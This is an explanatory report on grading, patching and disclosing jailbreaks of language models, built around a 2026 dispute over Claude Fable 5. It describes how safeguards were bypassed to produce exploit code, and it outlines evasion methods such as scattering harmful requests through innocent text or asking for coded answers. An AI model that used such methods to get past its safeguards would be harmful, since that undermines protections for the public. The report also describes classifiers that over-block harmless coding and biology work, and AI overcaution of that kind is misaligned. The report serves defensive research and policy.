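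A bookshop owner might forbid a chatbot to discuss a novel's last chapter at all, so that it doesn't reveal the murderer. A customer who gets it to say how many pages the chapter has bypassed the rule but still doesn't know who the murderer is. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes a jailbreak like this as minor, below the narrow and universal jailbreaks that produce something harmful.

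Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that finders in the biology programmes can't see the rubric a developer uses to grade their work. A jailbreak that one developer considers extremely serious may hardly concern another. Without the criteria, a finder can't tell whether another week's work would get a rejected report accepted, and has little basis for disputing the rejection. Similarly, when a developer announces that it has received no critical reports, policymakers don't know what it would have called critical.

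Developers have a reason to keep part of a rubric private, because a full marking guide for questions about pathogens would show an attacker which details matter most. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for a published rubric detailed enough for an expert in the field to work out whether a submission qualifies. A developer could publish the standard for accuracy and completeness, and the number of questions a technique must get the model to answer, while keeping the questions and reference answers secret.

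### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic based its scoring on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Others had already tried something similar for AI. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* presents a framework for scoring jailbreaks by severity, flexibility and real-world impact. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, is developing a broader system that also covers problems such as poisoned training data.

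Anthropic's draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, followed in July 2026. Anthropic worked on it with members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that use Anthropic's Mythos models for cyber defence. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

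Four scores determine a jailbreak's level. One of them, capability gain, measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. It reaches its maximum of 4 when misuse would have severe consequences and the model either produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts. The score is lower if the model produces many wrong answers and only an expert could pick out the right ones. If capability gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

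Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack on which the technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero. Ease of weaponisation depends on how much effort and skill a person needs to turn a known technique into a working attack, where skill means skill with language models rather than hacking. A jailbreak that takes days of delicate prompting but produces expert-level code would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponisation.

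Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, can score zero. The same jailbreak is therefore rated more severe if its finder posts it on social media than if they report it privately. That makes sense as a measure of danger, but it would be a bad basis for payment because more discreet finders would earn less. Anthropic's cyber programme doesn't pay finders, so the scoring doesn't currently affect their earnings.

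The grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Adding them makes sense if each extra point multiplies the danger, as each extra level is meant to. Suppose, for illustration, that a point on any of the four measures triples the danger. A jailbreak that scores two points higher than another for breadth and one point higher for discoverability, with the other scores equal, is then 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as dangerous, and its total is three points higher. Adding doesn't work for a jailbreak with no capability gain, which adds no danger however many people know about it, so the scale needs its separate rule for a capability gain of zero.

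The provisional level is a minimum. Graders may raise it if they think the sum understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives some possible grounds for raising it, without ruling out others:

- The model has produced something that demands a response by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. This applies even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The developer can't do much about the jailbreak soon, because it exploits a basic ability of the model.
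- The jailbreak is materially worse in combination with other weaknesses that remain open.

The ban on lowering the level prevents a developer from calculating a high severity and then assigning a lower one. It doesn't prevent lenient scoring at the start. If the developer decides that the uplift was zero, it has no further scores to add.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of a database attack that common tutorials already teach is CJS-0.

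Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how much a jailbreak's grade depends on when it happens. Log4Shell was a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If a jailbreak gets a model to find it today, the capability gain is zero because every scanner already detects the flaw, so the jailbreak is graded CJS-0.

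This is a sensible way to measure what one jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, but a poor way to track the overall danger from AI. If another company released a model that found new flaws for anyone who asked, similar jailbreaks of Fable 5 would lose most of their capability gain, and their grades would fall even though attackers had a new source of help. A series of low grades might therefore mean that safeguards were working well, or that attackers no longer needed to get past them.

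### The industry's second draft

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Kumari in *Explained*. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) reported that every member had published a framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk. These frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do before it needs extra safeguards. When somebody gets past those safeguards, the developer still has to decide how serious the bypass is.

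The Forum has since released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, also for cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores much like Anthropic's, each from zero to three. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The scores combine into a final rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how far the other scores can raise or lower it.

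Some of the Forum's criteria are concrete enough for two graders to apply in the same way. A jailbreak gets the top score for scope if it works, without being redesigned, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack work, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. It scores zero for discovery if finding it takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure, and three if anyone can look it up. It gets the top score for capability gain if it makes the model about as capable as it would be with no safeguards.

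The Forum also measures capability gain against a moving baseline of existing tools, which includes criminal services. Attackers can already pay somebody to flood a website with traffic until it stops working, so a jailbroken model that does this no better scores zero for capability gain. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a zero score can still be harmful. Developers should handle it under their ordinary policies and security ratings.

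Tom's Hardware found the two drafts strikingly similar but couldn't confirm whether Anthropic helped write the second. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises people not to rely on the framework in the meantime. Anthropic proposed in June using its own scale to decide how quickly to respond, so developers may grade jailbreaks by the earlier draft while the later one is still under discussion.

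The history of CVSS gives some reason for caution. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that a CVSS base score ignores whether attackers are using a flaw and how much the affected system matters. Security teams still used it for years to decide what to fix first, and the article cites research suggesting that this worked no better than picking flaws at random. CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based repair rules with a method that gives more weight to circumstances.

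Neither jailbreak draft has a separate score for where the model is running or for whether attackers are already using the jailbreak. The setting matters because the same technique is far more dangerous against an agent that controls a company's live systems than against a customer-service chatbot. Anthropic does treat active use as urgent, and says it would start deploying preliminary countermeasures at once if, for example, a jailbreak were being used to devastate power grids or banks.

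### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The dispute that prompted Anthropic's scale began in the week of June 9, 2026, when the company released two versions of the same model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

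Anthropic and the government agree on the main dates. Most of what is known about the hours before the suspension comes from anonymous sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. The times below are US Eastern.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models | Anthropic |
| June 11, evening | Amazon calls officials about its report; at least five other companies also call that evening or the next morning | Unnamed sources, Axios |
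| June 12, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model | Unnamed official, Axios |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | Unnamed Anthropic source, Axios |
| June 12, about 5.30 p.m. | The White House sends a letter imposing export controls | Axios; Anthropic confirms the controls |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 | Axios |
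| June 26 | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations | Anthropic |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls | Anthropic; the commerce secretary confirms it |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns | Anthropic |

The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

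Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration said it acted on national security grounds, fearing that hostile users could jailbreak the models. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that the government would not have stepped in if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. The company's side disputes how much chance it had to respond. An Anthropic source said the government described the threat only as a matter of national security. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection.

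Amazon has said very little on the record. Its spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. This suggests that officials approached Amazon, but the unnamed sources say Amazon made the calls. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* adds that Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with officials about advanced models in general. If both reports are right, Amazon began with the developer, as coordinated disclosure requires, but it is unclear why it went to the government so soon.

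Anthropic said at the time that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It argued that if such a finding justified recalling a model, developers could hardly release any new ones. It then tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the openly available Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit produced the same demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

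Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty expert who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and sided with Anthropic. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. Hers is the most useful outside opinion on the record because she gave her name and had read the report, though Anthropic showed it to her. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also considers the jailbreak minor at most, but admits knowing very little about the specifics.

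Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little or nothing new. On the draft scale, the capability gain would be zero and the finding would be rated CJS-0. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and it didn't describe how it had prompted the other models when it announced the results. The results also don't rule out that the same technique could have got something worse out of Fable 5. Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, and that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong.

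Anthropic also called what the model had done routine defensive work, which is a generous description of the exploit code. A few days later, Anthropic published lists that included exploit development in the high-risk work Fable 5's classifiers should block. By that standard the safeguard had failed, even if attackers gained nothing they didn't already have.

Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it had produced, while the government seems to have judged it by what might follow. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that Amazon's report persuaded officials that jailbreaks unlocking the model's dangerous abilities were imminent. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models weren't a national security threat because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. On this view, a small hole in Fable 5's safeguards mattered because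 the model behind them was so capable. Both concerns are reasonable, but a forecast that something worse will follow is much harder to check than a claim about what other models can do.

Anthropic considers the finding minor but still trained a new classifier in response. It says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, while CyberScoop puts the figure at 99.9%. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so developers who had nothing to do with the dispute now get more refusals.

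Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the restrictions but criticised the administration's policy as improvised and unpredictable. A common scale wouldn't have obliged the government to act differently, but it would at least have given officials an obvious test to request before imposing controls, namely whether weaker models could do the same thing. Officials might also have noticed that Anthropic's scale gives decisive weight to uplift, the point on which the company had defended itself in June. Measuring uplift is a sound principle, but Anthropic had just benefited from it when it wrote the scale.

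In a separate dispute that month, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards. Resilient Cyber treats this as an alleged jailbreak. Anthropic evidently didn't consider it serious. On June 30, without naming Pliny, it wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 and that the jailbreaks reported so far appeared minor.

A few striking answers are not enough to establish how severe a publicly claimed jailbreak is. They prove that a model sometimes fails to refuse, but not that the technique works on most questions in a field or that the answers are correct. FAR.AI's tests give Anthropic some support, since 1,500 attacks produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. But those attacks combined techniques that were already public, so they could have missed a new one. FAR.AI also published its results in late July, after Anthropic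 had strengthened the classifiers, so the results may not reflect how vulnerable the model was when Pliny attacked it in June.

### Lenient developers and trivial reports

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to grade jailbreaks too leniently. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, and admitting that somebody found a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. Gleave's organisation tests models for many leading developers before release. In his experience, the companies listen, but they dispute severity, set their own timetable for repairs and don't promise to act.

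Developers have an incentive to reject or downgrade jailbreak reports, but the complaints that they do so too readily come from people who find jailbreaks and want developers to take their findings seriously. To measure any leniency, independent experts would have to regrade a sample of rejected and downgraded reports without knowing the developer's decision. Developers' NDAs and unpublished rubrics make such a study almost impossible for an outsider, so developers can hardly cite the lack of evidence in their own favour.

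Developers reply that outsiders count bypasses that don't matter. They have a point, as the many simple jailbreaks at the DEF CON trial showed. A finder who wants attention benefits from calling every bypass serious, and a reader who can't judge an answer about chemistry may believe the claim.

For its leaderboard, FAR.AI found 448 distinct universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and 249 of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one that worked cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it had spent the equivalent of more than $14,200 without finding any. Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results weren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because jailbreaks differ in severity.

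Shah is right that a count doesn't measure severity. FAR.AI built its attacks by combining about 60 known techniques, so several hundred jailbreaks may exploit far fewer weaknesses. A jailbreak counted only if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a high-risk field. This threshold excludes one-off tricks and trivial requests, but it doesn't measure how much the answers would add to what an attacker already has. Anyone could also look up the techniques and try combining them. Similar jailbreaks for cyberattacks would probably score high for breadth and discoverability on Anthropic's scale, but the capability gain would still need to be assessed. Google could assess the gain from FAR.AI's jailbreaks by having specialists grade a sample of the answers.

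Some developers may grade jailbreaks too leniently, and some reported jailbreaks may be trivial. Both criticisms can be true, since they may concern different reports. An independent grader would help with both problems, because it could raise grades that developers set too low and reject inflated claims.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would start with appeals, which Cattell and colleagues had also proposed. An independent expert would apply the developer's published rubric to the disputed report. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published totals. A company that often overruled its reviewers would then have to explain why, without anyone revealing a prompt. In the longer term, they want a third-party organisation to grade reports from the start, using one rubric for all developers and bringing in specialists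 to check the answers.

Whoever runs the common rubric will need some independence from the companies being graded. Resilient Cyber warns that a scale owned by AI developers will have the same credibility problem as a scoring system run by software vendors, and suggests that OWASP is best suited to run it. The article's author acknowledges that he is a founding member of OWASP's AI scoring project. Its other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the rubric to OWASP would bring in outsiders while leaving developers involved.

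Independent graders have interests too. FAR.AI attracts attention when it finds failures, but depends on working relationships with developers. A government body such as CAISI has expertise and access, but the administration it belongs to was a party to the Fable 5 dispute. Using several graders and publishing how often they disagree would help.

An appeal also has to be practical. For biology and chemistry, the reviewer must be qualified to judge dangerous answers and trustworthy enough to see them. The developer has to keep the affected version of the model available, or the reviewer may test one that no longer has the problem. Appeals could cover only jailbreaks that the developer has reproduced but graded lower than the finder thinks they deserve, so that trivial claims don't overwhelm the reviewers. That would exclude finders whose reports the developer wrongly said it couldn't reproduce,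 so they would need a simpler first check, perhaps a fixed number of attempts to reproduce the jailbreak by somebody outside the company.

Speed matters most when a government is deciding whether to intervene. Officials imposed export controls about a day after Amazon's first reported call, and Anthropic published its comparison with weaker models 18 days after the controls took effect. To give officials even a provisional answer in time, a reviewer would have needed existing access to Fable 5, the rival models and Amazon's prompts.

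## How a jailbreak is fixed, and what one fix achieves

When a developer says it has patched a jailbreak, it has usually put a better filter around a model that could still give the harmful answer. This takes from hours to weeks. A good filter also stops many variants of the reported technique, but it may block harmless requests too, and the developer can't add it to copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

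### What "patched" can mean

In *After Cheap Discovery*, Sistany (2026) counts a software flaw as remediated only when it is no longer present in the product. Making the flaw harder to exploit while leaving it in place is a mitigation. By this standard, most fixes for jailbreaks are mitigations. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe an exception from Anthropic's 2024 bounty. One tester seemed to have a universal jailbreak, but the company traced the result to a programming error. The system kept sending the model's answer for up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged it, an error that a programmer can remove completely.

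The quickest fix is to block particular words. If customers of the bookshop chatbot learn the murderer's name by starting their question with a certain phrase, the owner can block that phrase within minutes, but the next customer will reword the question. A rule that matches a pattern of words covers more phrasings but still fails when an attacker changes the style of the request.

Retraining a classifier takes longer but covers more, because the developer can train it on many examples of the same kind of attack. The classifier still goes out of date, though. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks from 2023 and found that the share of later jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining the detector every week on its own labels, instead of new human ones, cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a setting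 that blocked one harmless request in a thousand. The researchers assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or adapt to it, so a classifier in real use may go out of date faster.

Training the model further is slower still. Piet and colleagues note that retraining a leading model takes so much time and money that its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. Further training may also achieve less. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own training blocked 14% of them, and adding classifiers raised this to over 95%. Anthropic had included many of the most effective attacks on current models, so the 14% is a poor guide to how many cruder attempts the training would block.

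Banning an account takes effect at once, but the technique still works for everyone else, and for the banned person if they open a new account. Monitoring, in which the developer reviews conversations afterwards, can reveal jailbreaks that nobody reported, but only after the attacker has the answer. Piet and colleagues tried a form of monitoring that separates a suspected jailbreak from the request it carries, attaches it to other harmful questions, and checks whether the model answers them. It missed more attacks overall than the weekly retrained detector but caught some unfamiliar ones that the detector missed. It also raised more false alarms, so they suggest using it to alert human analysts.

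### Blocking a class of attacks from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing one of them. For each of six known attack strategies, they gave a language model one successful example and told it to summarise the method, then write similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests. They generated 1,000 jailbreak attempts per strategy, mixed them with harmless requests from real users, and used the mixture to retrain the classifier that checked incoming prompts. They set the classifier's threshold so it refused about as many harmless requests as before.

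On average across three language models, the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell by 99.6%, or more than 240-fold. To imitate an attacker who adapts, Peng and colleagues also used altered versions that the classifier had never seen, and the success rate of these fell by 93.6%, or more than fifteenfold. When they retrained the classifier only on repeated copies of the original example, about 12% of all attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% after the full 1,000 attempts to generate more examples from it. They also tested four other defences. One of these, pattern-matching rules, did nearly as well against the original strategies but noticeably worse against the altered ones.

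Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions in advance, whereas a real attacker would keep trying until one worked. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew how the method worked might design attacks to evade it. They also say the method suits dangers that build up over many exchanges. It is too late when a single answer can do great harm, because the fix begins only after the first successful attack.

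Sangfor Technologies, a security company in Shenzhen, has since used a similar method on live traffic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company updates the classifier it sells to banks and other businesses. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. The system then generates about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmless. It keeps all the samples that the current classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, plus some of the easier ones. It trains a new version on these and on samples kept from earlier rounds, so that fixing one weakness doesn't reopen another.

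Each round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, whereas Sangfor's staff had needed 40 to 90 hours by hand. Between April and June 2026 the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language that the models writing the samples handled badly, and staff took over. Ming and colleagues also tested the classifier on attacks reproduced from three published papers and kept out of its training. Its scores rose from 71–82 to 92–97 on a 100-point measure that penalises both missed attacks and wrongly blocked requests.

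These figures come from the company itself and cover only single requests and exchanges. Three of the six threats that the paper describes in detail were new harmful topics rather than jailbreaks. Still, the figures show a version of the method working outside a laboratory, fast enough to matter for disclosure.

Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty because, it says, they take long-term work to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, and results from Peng's team and from Sangfor support this. A developer can do something useful about one report within days. These methods need somebody to supply the examples, so Peng and colleagues recommend responsible disclosure and bounties.

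Google is right that some weaknesses need more than extra training data. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two that Anthropic found in its own safeguards. At the time, one classifier read only the prompt and another read only the answer. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through innocent text, or have the model answer in a code that made no sense without the prompt. More training examples could not have enabled the second classifier to interpret such coded answers, because it never saw the prompt. Anthropic had to change the design, and tested a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. The new design made the safeguards about 50% more expensive to run.

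But Anthropic knew what to redesign because testers had found the weaknesses. A problem that takes a long time to solve is a reason to collect reports about it. Google would have a better case for turning away minor jailbreaks, which could arrive in very large numbers, and could do so with a severity threshold.

### How long it takes to get past the classifiers

Anthropic has tested successive versions of its classifiers by paying people to attack them. For the 2024 bounty, it invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 of those invited took an active part. They were given ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A technique counted as universal if it got all ten answered in at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports met this standard. According to Sharma and colleagues, the most successful participants mostly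 reworded questions to sound harmless, or elicited very long answers that gained marks from the automatic grader.

In February 2025 Anthropic put a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers online for a week and invited anyone to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their techniques universal and another borderline. It points out that participants could check their answers with an automatic grader, which a real attacker would lack, and that it deliberately left the classifiers unchanged all week.

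That May, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for each verified universal jailbreak of an updated system protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues later reported tests of several designs, one of which protected the same model.

| System tested | Effort | Universal jailbreaks | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2024 bounty | About 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | None | $95,000 |
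| Public demonstration, February 2025 | About 3,700 hours, 339 people | One, and one borderline | $55,000 |
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 queries | Four, after 27 hours each on average | – |
| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 queries | One, after 100 hours | – |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 queries | None in the bounty, but outside experts found some | – |
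| Production version with internal probes | Over 1,700 hours | None | – |

The probes in the last version are simple detectors that read the model's internal activity as it writes. They add almost no computation because they use values the model has already computed.

The trend looks encouraging but rests on small numbers. The 100-hour figure comes from one jailbreak, and testers reported their own time. Cunningham and colleagues also counted a wider group of serious jailbreaks, those that answered more than five of the eight questions. Testers found 13 of these in the older design and two in its replacement, which received about a third as many queries. If the new design had been no better, testers would still have had roughly a one-in-five chance of finding two or fewer.

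The standard for success also seems to have shifted. For the two middle systems, a jailbreak counted as universal if its answers had half the detail of an unprotected model's. For the last two, Cunningham and colleagues say only that no technique matched an unprotected model's detail on every question, which is a harder standard for a jailbreak to meet. They add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks of the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty in which nobody succeeds therefore shows only that the invited testers didn't find a jailbreak in the time they had.

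All of these are the developer's own results. FAR.AI's leaderboard is independent, but it relied on public techniques, so it doesn't measure how long an expert with new ideas would need.

### What a fix costs other users

The main drawback of a stricter classifier is that it blocks more harmless requests (false positives). The prototype that survived the 2024 bounty would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which no company could accept in a product. A later version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing. The production version that Cunningham and colleagues describe flags 0.05% of traffic. On a service with a million conversations a day, it would interrupt 500 of them, compared with 3,800 for the later version.

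Averages don't show which users a safeguard affects most. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all questions about biology and sent them to a weaker model, including questions from people trying to understand their symptoms or a laboratory result. Anthropic knowingly chose this over delaying the whole model by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that staff then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with experts and retraining it. Biology requests diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85%, but professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.

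A developer can also reduce false positives by allowing something it used to block. In September 2026 Anthropic said its newest cyber safeguards blocked 60% fewer harmless requests, partly because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits for them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June, so within three months Anthropic permitted much of the behaviour it had trained a new classifier to block.

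A fix doesn't have to make a system refuse more harmless requests. Before Sangfor retrained its classifier on role-play jailbreaks, the classifier blocked two thirds of harmless role-play requests along with the attacks. After retraining, it blocked under 2% of the harmless requests, because the training data included harmless role-play as well as attacks. A developer in a hurry can block everything that resembles a jailbreak technique first, and do the slower work of distinguishing attacks from harmless requests later.

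### Copies that a fix doesn't reach

Classifiers, bans and monitoring all depend on the developer controlling the computer that runs the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without a classifier, and the developer has no account to ban and no conversations to review. Further training doesn't change copies that people have already downloaded.

This also limits what a fix to a hosted model can achieve. Fable 5's new classifier blocks the technique Amazon's researchers used to get an exploit demonstration, but Anthropic found in tests that anyone with a copy of Kimi K2.7, whose weights are public, can still get the same demonstration.

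### Whether removing one jailbreak lowers the risk

In 2004 Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, asked whether looking for software vulnerabilities was a good idea. As Sistany restates the argument, removing one flaw from a program that has a great many leaves the total almost unchanged, and an attacker uses another. The repair still costs money, and customers have to install it. Rescorla also doubted the value of finding a flaw that somebody else would have found anyway, which depends on how often people rediscover flaws.

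The argument about numbers seems to fit the two leading models in which FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks. One was Gemini 3.1 Pro, in which it found 249 at a cost of about $278 each. If every jailbreak is equally easy to find, the expected cost of finding one is inversely proportional to the number left. On that assumption, if Google blocked only one of the 249, the next attacker's expected cost would rise by about a dollar.

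But a developer rarely has to block only one prompt. Many of the 249 must share parts, since FAR.AI combined only about 60 techniques. On the same assumption, a retrained classifier that blocked nine in ten of them would raise the cost of finding another to about $2,800. That wouldn't deter a determined group with money, but it would deter the merely curious, and a longer search gives the developer more chances to notice. FAR.AI spent far more on the other two models and found no universal jailbreaks, so language models don't inevitably have a high density of them.

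Classifiers can also make the remaining jailbreaks less useful. An attacker may have to disguise both the question and the answer, which makes the model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions. It normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% and 32.3% under two such attacks. A novice who can't tell which answers are wrong gets much less help from such a model. But accuracy fell much less under one attack than the other, so attackers can probably find disguises that reduce it even less.

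Rescorla's argument is therefore strong against fixing jailbreaks one prompt at a time, but much weaker against using each report to train the model against a whole class of jailbreaks. When a model has hundreds of jailbreaks, fixing the reported one achieves little by itself, and the report is more useful for showing the developer which kind of technique works.

### How long developers take

Outsiders know very little about how quickly developers fix jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how many jailbreaks finders report for each model, how severe they are, and how long the developer takes to fix them.

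The Fable 5 case gives a rough idea of how long a fix takes. Anthropic announced its new classifier 18 days after the government imposed controls. The work may have taken less time, because Anthropic didn't say when the classifier was ready, or more, because Amazon reportedly told the company about the jailbreak before the controls. Anthropic also had an exceptional reason to hurry, because its newest models were offline. It has since said that it is creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Reports should therefore be read sooner, but Anthropic gave no deadline for fixes.

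Software fixes are better documented. Sistany cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which covers flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. Organisations fully fixed 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. These figures measure how long customers take to deal with flaws that are already public, so most of that delay has no equivalent for a hosted model. The time software vendors take to write a patch would be a fairer comparison.

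If AI developers start publishing how long they take to fix jailbreaks, an average alone could mislead, because it leaves out jailbreaks they never fixed. Sistany suggests reporting the share of known flaws that a vendor has fixed. For jailbreaks, a developer would also have to say what it counts as fixed, for instance how often the reported technique still works and how often its variants do. Even that share can make a company look better than it is if the company doesn't look for problems. For example, a developer with no channel for jailbreak reports could fix the only two its staff had noticed and report that it had fixed every known jailbreak.

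## When a jailbreak is published: before the fix, after it, or never

Some finders have published a jailbreak within a day or so of a model's release. Others have waited months for a fix, or signed contracts that stop them from ever publishing. Waiting gives the developer time to protect users, but attackers may already be using the same technique. The amount of detail matters as much as the date, because announcing that a jailbreak exists helps attackers much less than publishing the prompt.

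### From immediate posting to permanent silence

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-OSS, two models whose weights anyone can download. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) reports that the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced on X on August 6 that he had broken their safeguards. He listed methamphetamine, petrol bombs, the nerve agent VX and malware. OpenAI had just opened a $500,000 challenge for finding and reporting new risks in these models, so he had a private channel and chose not to use it. Private notice would have achieved less than usual, because OpenAI couldn't change copies people had already downloaded, but it could still have given companies that host the models time to add a classifier.

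Pliny also made his disputed claim about Claude Fable 5 in public, shortly after the model's release in June 2026. SecurityWeek explains that Fable 5 automatically passed sensitive questions to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A screenshot of a harmful answer therefore wouldn't prove which model had written it. In July he reportedly announced a universal jailbreak but withheld it for a disclosure period. Such an announcement pressures the developer without giving attackers the prompt, but outsiders can't tell whether the jailbreak is serious or exaggerated until the finder releases more.

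Rich Barton-Cooper told developers about a jailbreak before publishing, a case he describes in *From safety research prompt to cross model universal* (2026). In 2025 he was building monitors for AI agents at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He wrote a prompt that generated examples of agents misbehaving and planned to publish the code. On September 9 he wondered whether somebody could misuse the prompt, and within two or three hours he had turned it into a jailbreak that worked reliably on one model. About three days later he had confirmed that it worked on three of the four leading models he tried.

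He began notifying developers that month and published a redacted account more than ten months later. By then some developers had fixed the problem, while others had released new models that were still vulnerable. xAI's later models mostly resisted the jailbreak, but he couldn't confirm that the company had acted on his report.

Under a fixed embargo, the finder publishes after an agreed number of days. The researchers who got ChatGPT to output parts of its training data, for example, published after 90 days. Mozilla's bounty programme, 0DIN, also waits before publishing, but the wait varies. One jailbreak record went public 377 days after its disclosure date (0DIN, 2026), while *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Apocalyptic Scenario" Tactic* (0DIN, 2025) went public after 135 days. 0DIN rates both jailbreaks as low severity, so severity alone doesn't explain the difference.

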